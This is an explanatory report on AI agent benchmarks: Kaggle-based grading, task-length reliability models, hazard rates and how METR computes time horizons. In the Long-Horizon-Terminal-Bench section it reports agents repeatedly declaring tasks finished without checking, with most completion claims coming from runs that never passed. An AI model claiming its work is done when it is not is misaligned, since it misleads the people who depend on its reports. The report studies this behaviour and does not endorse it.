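MLE-bench uses different test data from the original Kaggle competitions, because Kaggle often keeps the answers secret even after a competition ends. Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set and compared the agent's score on it with people's scores on the original. They checked that sample submissions scored similarly on both sets, and they expected scores on the two sets to be comparable, especially on average.

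### KompeteAI's check against Kaggle

Kulibaba and colleagues tested this assumption by submitting agents' work to Kaggle itself. They used older Lite competitions that still accept late entries and ran six combinations of agent and model once each. Medal rates ranged from 13% to 27% by MLE-bench's grading and from 7% to 13% on Kaggle's real leaderboards.

The percentages are based on very few medals. If the check covered the 15 older competitions in the team's own benchmark, as the percentages suggest, each agent won two to four medals by MLE-bench's grading and one or two on Kaggle. All six agents won fewer medals on Kaggle, and the two gradings rarely agreed on which competitions an agent had earned medals in. AIDE with o1-preview won three medals on MLE-bench and one on Kaggle, in a competition where MLE-bench gave it none. Kulibaba and colleagues published no above-median rates for this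 comparison, so how much MLE-bench inflates those rates is unknown.

The KompeteAI team also tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, whose human entrants had nearly the same tools as the agents. No agent won a medal. The team's own system, KompeteAI, did best, finishing ahead of 14% of human entrants on average, far below the median. On the older competitions, it finished ahead of 47.6%. The team describes the newer result as "surpassing human performance in 14% of cases", which could be misread as the share of competitions in which KompeteAI beat the median human.

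Part of that drop may come from losing the advantage of newer tools. The recent contests also offered large prizes and attracted strong competitors, and the models' training data may have included published solutions to the older ones. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also used 2025 systems with a six-hour limit, mostly running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't show how an agent like Pro² Agent would do in a live competition today. The 84% result comes from older contests, and nobody has yet run the newer agents on recent ones.

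### A board game with a measured human baseline

Epoch AI recruited people to do the same task as the agents in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test outside machine learning. The task is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. The part used in the test takes an experienced player two to four hours. An agent plays it ten times and can keep notes from one game to the next. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games.

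In July and August 2026, 15 people played on a website built on the same game engine, with information as close as possible to what the agents had. Two dropped out early, so the median is the seventh-best score among the remaining 13. Epoch AI paid the players $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of up to 50% for a high score. We know far more about how these people worked than about the entrants in any Kaggle competition, but the group was small and came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators.

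In Epoch AI's early experiments, agents scored well below an expert human and didn't improve with practice. That changed with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human players.

GPT-6 Astra's first results depended heavily on one card, which lets a player avoid much of the planning around fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was. The best human player had exploited it too, so this was legitimate play. Epoch AI still banned the card on September 22, to test more than the discovery of a single trick. GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from games without it. The human players competed before the ban, so the current comparison puts the agents at a slight disadvantage.

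Practice has also started to help. In July, agents that played ten games did no better than agents that played two, and sometimes did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, argued in July that the setup for notes and memory held the agents back. Epoch AI rejected most of the changes the auditor proposed, because it thinks agents should manage their own notes as part of the skill being tested. The auditor may be right that agents could learn more with better support, but the newer models improved without most of those changes.

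## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that it never recovers from. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins everything. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

| Steps the agent gets right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 239 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
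|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 9% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 79% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 6,931 steps |

The table includes 239 steps because that was the average length of a run in the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. To have a 50% chance of completing that many steps without a mistake, an agent needs a 99.71% chance of getting each one right, or about one mistake in 345 steps. An error rate that low would hardly show up in a test of short questions, but it would cause half of these runs to fail.

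The same arithmetic means that a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks possible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the length *H* at which success falls to a chosen level *s* as

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. To have the same chance on a task twice as long, it must get 99.5% of steps right, and doubling the length again takes about 99.75%. On a benchmark of single steps, these gains of half a point and a quarter of a point would look like progress coming to an end, even though each one doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

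Scores on long tasks can also be a misleading measure of progress. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% accuracy per step makes only a fifth as many mistakes, but its success rate on 239-step tasks rises only from almost zero to 9%. Improving again to 99.9% per step raises that success rate to 79%.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this idea to METR's data, measuring tasks by the time a person would need instead of by steps. He hypothesised that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time. The chance of failing at the next moment, having survived so far, is called the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and this equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with an even chance of completing a one-day job would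 then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day job.

This version doesn't require defining a step. A 60-minute task carries the same risk of failure whether we count it as one piece of work or six ten-minute pieces.

A constant failure rate also leads to a testable prediction. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data were.

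Other models fit less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's figures are 3.1 hours and at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most 0.19.

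A ratio below 0.32 means that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard rate would allow. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 289 minutes, it would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR estimates 80%. The agent does worse on short tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict, and better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

### Why the decline is more gradual

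Success may fall more slowly than it would if every task had the same error rate, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on average once in 1,000 steps on half of a benchmark's tasks, and once in 20 steps on the other half. Over 100 steps, it completes 90% of the easy tasks and under 1% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. Over 200 steps, it completes 82% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 41% overall. With the same error rate on every task, doubling the length would have cut success from 46% to 21%. Success falls less in this example, even though the risk per step is constant within each task, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 100 steps and making them longer barely lowers the overall score.

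Agents might also become more reliable as they work. An agent that has spent an hour on a program may have written tests that catch its later mistakes, or learned enough about the code to repair them quickly. Repair makes the hazard rate fall during a task only if the agent gets better at it as it works. If the agent always repairs the same share of its errors, its half-life is longer than it would be without repair, but its hazard rate is still constant.

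Ord noticed a gradual decline in METR's results for people, too. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier failures, but that combining results from people of different ability could also produce this curve.

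He gave up the constant rate for agents in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the task's length, *s* sets the scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard rate falls (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1). Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's figures for recent models.

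The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He concludes that nobody knows the true 99% horizons, although much useful work needs at least that much reliability.

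### Testing the same task twice

Even a perfectly measured success curve can't show whether the hazard rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves this for the type of curve METR uses. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks of unequal difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, could have produced the curve. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview meet that condition. Tasks in which the hazard rate rises as the agent works could also have produced the same curves.

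Zhao gets more information from repeated runs. At a constant hazard rate, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task in both of two runs as to complete an equally difficult two-hour task in one run, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If agents succeed in both one-hour runs more often than in the single two-hour run, the second hour of a task must be riskier than the first. Both one-hour runs use the same task, so the comparison still works when some tasks are much harder than others.

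If a model's hazard rate (its chance of failing at each moment, given that it hasn't failed yet) were constant, two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. In METR's original data, they were about as likely as one success on a 79-minute task, by the median estimate for the five strongest models. This suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

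METR's newer data are less clear. In the main analysis, nine of the ten strongest models again show a rising rate, but none does when Zhao includes only tasks that people were timed doing. Zhao's method also assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. No model shows a clearly falling rate, but a falling rate is still possible.

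Zhao also points out that a rising rate may have nothing to do with what happens during a run. The difficulty of a task for an agent may simply grow faster than the time a person needs for it. A forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, goes further and treats length purely as a measure of difficulty. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is closely related to chess ratings, gives the chance that one player beats another from the strengths of the two. If the agent's strength is its 50% horizon *h* and the task's strength is its length *t*, the chance of success is

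P(success) = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet but is still too high for Claude Opus 4.5. On this account, a sixteen-hour task is like one strong opponent, rather than the long series of weak ones in Ord's original account. Chen and colleagues consider it unresolved whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

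### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty requires a task that gets longer without getting harder. Sinha and colleagues built one from simple addition. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions supplied the plan and the knowledge the model needed.

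In the first test, seven models of different sizes had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first turn right, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its success rate would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models were therefore getting less accurate as the task went on.

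To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer input by itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and larger models were just as prone to it. They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

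Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, didn't have this problem and could do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions in one turn when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100.

Self-conditioning in this form probably explains little about today's agents, since most leading ones use reasoning models. It might also explain little of the rising hazard rate that Zhao found in strong models. However, a wrong conclusion in an agent's notes is harder to correct than a wrong total, which is easy to recompute. Such a conclusion can mislead the agent for the rest of a run, as DeepSeek-V3's theory of colour did in the genetics laboratory.

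### Repairing errors

The formula *p*ⁿ doesn't account for the fact that agents often fix their mistakes. If an agent mistypes a file name, the terminal returns an error message and the agent can correct the command in the next step. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of its steps then contain a lasting mistake, and its chance of getting through 239 steps rises from 9% to 79%. An agent that gets better at repairing its mistakes can therefore become much more reliable on long tasks, even if it makes just as many.

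METR saw this kind of improvement in an early comparison, for which its researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled when they had to go looking for information and when the environment gave them no clear feedback, which makes mistakes harder to notice and fix.

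Repairs also take time, so under a strict time limit an agent may fail without having made a single fatal mistake.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) built error correction into every step of a task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

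The system, called MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for each move. The call receives only the information needed for that move, so earlier mistakes and irrelevant text don't pile up in the model's context. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It also discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too.

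If the model gives the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the vote picks the right move with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

A model that is 99% accurate on each move would have practically no chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle if it answered only once per move. Requiring a lead of three votes before accepting each move raises the chance of getting every move right to about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%, because the extra vote cuts the error rate per move by a factor of about 100. Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error, and that relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

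Voting works in this puzzle because every step has a single best answer and a program can check whether two answers match. Most steps in an agentic benchmark aren't like that. Two engineers may fix the same bug with different code, and a system that counts only exact matches would treat their fixes as votes for different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model could make mistakes too.

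Voting also helps only when the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct result to about 16%. An agent that can run a test on each answer doesn't need the right answer to be the most common.

Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as a step, and they acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. An agent repairing an unfamiliar program has to work out the steps itself, and it may choose the wrong ones. The experiment shows that a task with many small, well-defined steps need not end in failure, but it is much weaker evidence about projects that nobody has yet divided into such steps.

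### How long runs end

Most failed runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench don't end with an obvious fatal mistake. Li and colleagues sorted 660 failed runs from the first version by how they ended. Four in five ran out of time, the agent stopped on its own in 124 (19%), and faults in the harness ended most of the rest.

Runs that timed out had an average reward between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so a few more minutes wouldn't have been enough for most of them to finish. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out many correct actions in a row but can't turn them into a finished product in the time available. A time-out alone doesn't show what caused the delay, though. The agent may have made mistakes and repaired them, spent time on an approach that didn't work, or run on a slow model.

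In 14 of the runs that ended early, the agent had earned a reward of at least 0.75 but stopped before fixing what was left. Seven of these runs, each by a different model, came from a single task in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters with about 600 documents. All seven stopped with about 20 minutes left and rewards between 0.80 and 0.87. Because they stopped at a similar point, the task itself may make unfinished work look complete. Some other runs stopped with much less done. The runs that Kimi K2.6 ended early had an average reward of only 0.11.

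Version 2.0 of the benchmark shows more clearly how often agents wrongly claim to have finished, because a false claim no longer ends the run. Li and colleagues found that 92% of all completion claims came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol after eight. On tasks they didn't solve, Astra averaged 24 claims per run, Sol 17 and MiniMax M3 58.

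These counts probably exaggerate how often agents misjudge their work. An agent faces little penalty for a rejected claim, so claiming to be finished is an easy way to get feedback. A single failed run can also add dozens of claims to the total. Even so, these models made their first claims after seven or eight minutes on tasks with a three-hour limit, which suggests that they often declare the work done without checking it thoroughly.

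In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 lower than it was after 30 or 60 minutes. These were mostly games and puzzles, where a bad move can spoil a good position. Agents that kept repeating the same commands also tended to score lower. But among the 800 runs that used the full three hours and still failed, simple counts of commands didn't show which had made more progress.

The failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. On 24 of the 77 tasks, no model passed, and on nine of those, no model earned a reward above 0.2. In eight of those nine, the agent had to find and repair faults in an existing program or analysis. All tasks had the same time limit, so these differences fit the idea that unequal difficulty shapes the success curve.

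### Where agents lose progress

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, with three runs per task and time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution, such as a slow program, which the agent has to improve. The grader scores every version the agent saves, so the researchers could see when the solution got better or worse during a run.

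They divided the work into three parts and scored each from 0 to 1. *Solution framing* measures how quickly the agent finds a good approach, *execution* measures how reliably it turns its ideas into working code, and *feedback control* measures how well it keeps its best results and recovers from changes that make things worse.

Every model scored high on execution, from 0.880 to 0.967. Scores ranged from 0.473 to 0.612 for framing and from 0.772 to 0.928 for feedback control. The high execution scores suggest that these agents rarely fail because they can't write code that runs. The lower framing scores don't establish that finding an approach is the main obstacle, because the three scales aren't directly comparable. The framing score also partly measures the same thing as the final score, since it is based on the best results reached during the run.

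The obstacle also depends on the kind of task. When writing fast code for graphics processors, agents struggled to find good approaches (0.370) but were good at keeping their gains (0.924). When developing machine-learning models, they wrote code that nearly always worked (0.985) but were worse at keeping their gains (0.743).

Two models can also reach similar final scores in different ways. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652, with identical framing scores. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on feedback control. But Gemini 3.1 Pro saved only about two or three graded versions per run, against about ten for GPT-5.5, so it had fewer chances to make its work worse. When a change did lower the score, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the loss.

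On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro's final score was only 80% of the best score it reached during the run, while every other model retained at least 93%. Part of that loss should be easy to prevent, since a harness can save the best version and restore it at the end.

The strongest model led the weakest by 0.122 when the researchers counted only the best of three runs, and by 0.237 when they averaged all three. The weaker models could often produce a competitive result, but less reliably than the stronger ones.

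The team also tested whether an agent's history helps or harms it. Around the middle of a run, they restarted the agent with the current version of its work but without its earlier context, notes or code comments. They then compared its next version with that of an agent that had kept everything. Six of the seven models scored higher on average with their history, by 0.036 to 0.145. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.013 lower because of a few unfinished versions that scored zero.

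In the addition task of Sinha and colleagues, a record full of errors made performance worse. In these longer projects, agents could also learn from the record which ideas had failed and which settings worked. It still misled them sometimes, when an agent had drawn a conclusion too early or settled on an approach that couldn't improve much further. A system like MAKER, which starts each step with almost no history, avoids that danger but loses what the agent has learned.

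## How is a time horizon computed, and why can percentage scores lag behind it?

METR's time horizon summarizes an agent's results on tasks of many lengths as a single amount of human time. METR calculates it from the same passes and failures that make up a percentage score, so a rising horizon isn't separate evidence that agents are improving. But a horizon can double several times while the pass rate on a long benchmark rises only a few points with each doubling.

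### From timed people to a curve

The method starts with timing people as they do the tasks. The suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had 170 tasks, and METR enlarged it to 228 in January 2026. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Another task, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

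METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. To calculate a task's length, METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. If METR has no usable timing for a task, it estimates the length.

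METR treats a few machine-learning research tasks, from a suite called RE-Bench, differently. It asked people to get the best result they could in eight hours, so it counts each task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average human score.

Next, an agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR counts each run as a pass or a failure, after checking for runs that cheated. An agent that passes six runs out of eight has a success rate of 75% on that task. METR then fits a curve to all these success rates, using a formula called logistic regression:

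ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. For each agent, the fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

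Solving for *P* gives the curve itself:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When a task's human time equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2, so *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 1, the curve is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

*h*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

The 1/4 is the ratio of failures to successes at 80%. Because two numbers fix the whole curve, METR doesn't measure the 50% and 80% horizons independently. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, points out that getting better at very long tasks can, oddly, shorten an agent's 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve.

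### What one doubling is worth

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Taking the first figure as 16 hours, the two are log₂(16/3.1) = 2.37 doublings apart. Over that range, the log-odds of success fall from ln 4 = 1.386 to zero, so each doubling of task length lowers them by 1.386 / 2.37 = 0.585. If both horizons doubled, the log-odds of success on a given task would rise by the same amount.

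If every task in a benchmark would take a person 64 hours, an agent with a 16-hour horizon is two doublings short, so its log-odds of success are −1.17 and it passes 24% of the tasks. It passes 36% when its horizon reaches 32 hours and 50% when it reaches 64.

| 50% horizon | Success on 64-hour tasks | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | – |
| 4 hours | 9% | 4 |
| 8 hours | 15% | 6 |
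| 16 hours | 24% | 9 |
| 32 hours | 36% | 12 |
| 64 hours | 50% | 14 |
| 128 hours | 64% | 14 |
| 256 hours | 76% | 12 |
| 512 hours | 85% | 9 |
| 1,024 hours | 91% | 6 |
| 2,048 hours | 95% | 4 |

Raising the score from 5% to 95% takes about ten doublings of the time horizon, or 40 months if each doubling takes four months. Over that period the horizon grows a thousandfold, from two hours to roughly a working year. The score rises slowly at first, then by about 14 points every four months, then slowly again near the top.

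These figures are only illustrative. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has no data to constrain the curve at 64 hours. If the true 50% horizon is higher and the 80% horizon stays at 3.1 hours, the slope is shallower and the percentage rises even more slowly. The slope isn't unique to one model, though. When METR fitted a single slope to all the models it had tested, its results for Claude Opus 4.6 implied a slope of about 0.58 per doubling.

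A percentage score rises even more slowly when a benchmark mixes short and long tasks. Suppose half of the tasks take 4 hours and half take 256 hours. When an agent's time horizon doubles from 16 to 32 hours, its average pass rate rises from 43% to 50%. If every task took 32 hours, the pass rate would rise from 36% to 50%. The rise is smaller in the mixed benchmark because the agent already passes most of the short tasks and is still far from passing most of the long ones.

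By the same arithmetic, a doubling of the horizon represents less improvement when the curve is shallower. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI output on a wide range of job tasks and found that success fell only gently with task length. If the slope were 0.1 per doubling, an agent that improved from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length would multiply its horizon by about 17, which would make modest progress look dramatic. They instead measure progress by the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years on tasks lasting between five minutes and 24 hours.

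### Why some scores rise faster

Some scores have risen much faster than a slope of 0.585 predicts. METR's 50% horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. With that slope, the average score on eight-hour tasks should have risen from 40% to 58%. METR rates each of the five RE-Bench tasks at eight hours. Opus 4.5 averaged 40% on them, always passing one and averaging 25% on the other four. METR reports that Opus 4.6 averaged over 96% on those four. If it also always passed the fifth, its overall average was about 97%.

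Five tasks are a very small sample, and METR drew attention to them because their results had changed so much. All five require the agent to optimise something, which METR notes Opus 4.6 seems especially good at. So a single new model can take a small set of similar tasks from mostly failed to almost entirely solved.

METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects. Among models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's own tasks. Part of that gap may come from how SWE-bench Verified's human times were obtained. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors took much longer than estimated on the easiest problems, and the low estimates make older models' horizons too short and the growth since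 then too fast.

Tasks of the same length can differ in how hard they are for agents. This makes success fall gradually with task length, and it also makes scores rise slowly as agents improve. It probably explains much of the difference between METR's shallow curve and a fast-rising benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has only eight-hour tasks, all equally hard for agents, and each doubling of an agent's horizon adds 2 to its log-odds of success. An agent that scores 50% would score 88% after one doubling. Now suppose half of the tasks are as hard for agents as typical two-hour tasks and the other half are as hard as typical 32-hour tasks. The agent still starts at 50%, because it passes nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, but one doubling raises its score only to 56%.

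METR's results look more like the uneven case. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it passed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs of other models show the same pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four runs in a row. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the agent would need an 84% chance of passing each run, and with a slope of 0.585 that length would be about a seventh of the ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría found that it was a little under half the horizon. An agent that passes a task once is therefore likely to pass it again, and much of the uncertainty about whether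 it will pass a task of a given length comes from which task it gets.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If METR records a 30-minute task as taking two hours, an agent that passes it seems better at long tasks than it is. Likewise, an agent that fails a long task recorded as short seems worse at short tasks than it is. Such errors are common. In a March 2026 note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four.

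To estimate the effect of noise in the task times, METR added more noise, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with none. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and slightly raised the 80% horizon. These figures imply a slope of about 0.54 per doubling instead of 0.41, so rising from 5% to 95% would take 11 doublings instead of 14. METR stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain.

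How quickly a new benchmark's score rises therefore depends on how much its tasks vary in length and difficulty. If the builders choose tasks that current models all fail for similar reasons, the score may stay near zero for a long time and then climb within months. If the tasks vary widely, the score will rise slowly even though the agents are improving at the same speed.

### How much the analysis changes the result

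METR's March note also explains an error in its curve fitting, which METR corrected on March 3, 2026. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their 50% horizons were too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 80% horizons had generally been too short.

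Even without the penalty, failures on very easy tasks can make a curve too shallow. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, but agents occasionally fail them, and the fit can account for those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

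In March, Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model METR had tested, and few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate dropped off.

| How METR analysed Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks with public solutions | 7 hours 11 minutes |
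| Leaving out those tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All the alternatives lower the estimate, though METR says that reasonable choices generally give results within its wide margins of error, often a factor of two in each direction. These corrections are large for a single model but smaller relative to the pace of growth. If the time horizon doubles every four months, cutting the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes less than three months of progress, and cutting it to 5 hours 20 minutes removes less than five.

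The choice of tasks can matter as much as the analysis. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, criticizes the suite for having only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where that year's leading models fell. It also suggests that the horizon may add little information to ordinary accuracy. A commenter replied that the case for exponential progress rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets, not just on those few tasks. Kwa similarly stands by the long-run trend, though he writes that he doesn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

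Jonas Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because its method ignores how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. He estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random.

Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects the variation, since METR fits it to all the tasks of each length, hard and easy. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method, though he still thought it matched neither of his two definitions. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were so low because Moss had treated estimated human times as measured ones. The two reanalyses disagree with METR in opposite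 directions, which suggests that the 80% horizon is much less certain than its precise values imply.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, based on which questions each student answers correctly. They estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, and allowed the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to be nonlinear.

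Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model good enough for two-minute tasks is therefore nearly good enough for half-hour ones, so a small gain in ability raises its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

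The new curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's approach, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two nearly coincide. The flat stretch therefore affects estimates of past horizons more than current ones, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The finding isn't settled, because Moss saw little curvature in METR's data in February and considered a straight line adequate.

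Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. They rescaled the results to fit METR's chart, and the two series were almost identical. METR's figures may therefore measure ability on its tasks well, even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can do.

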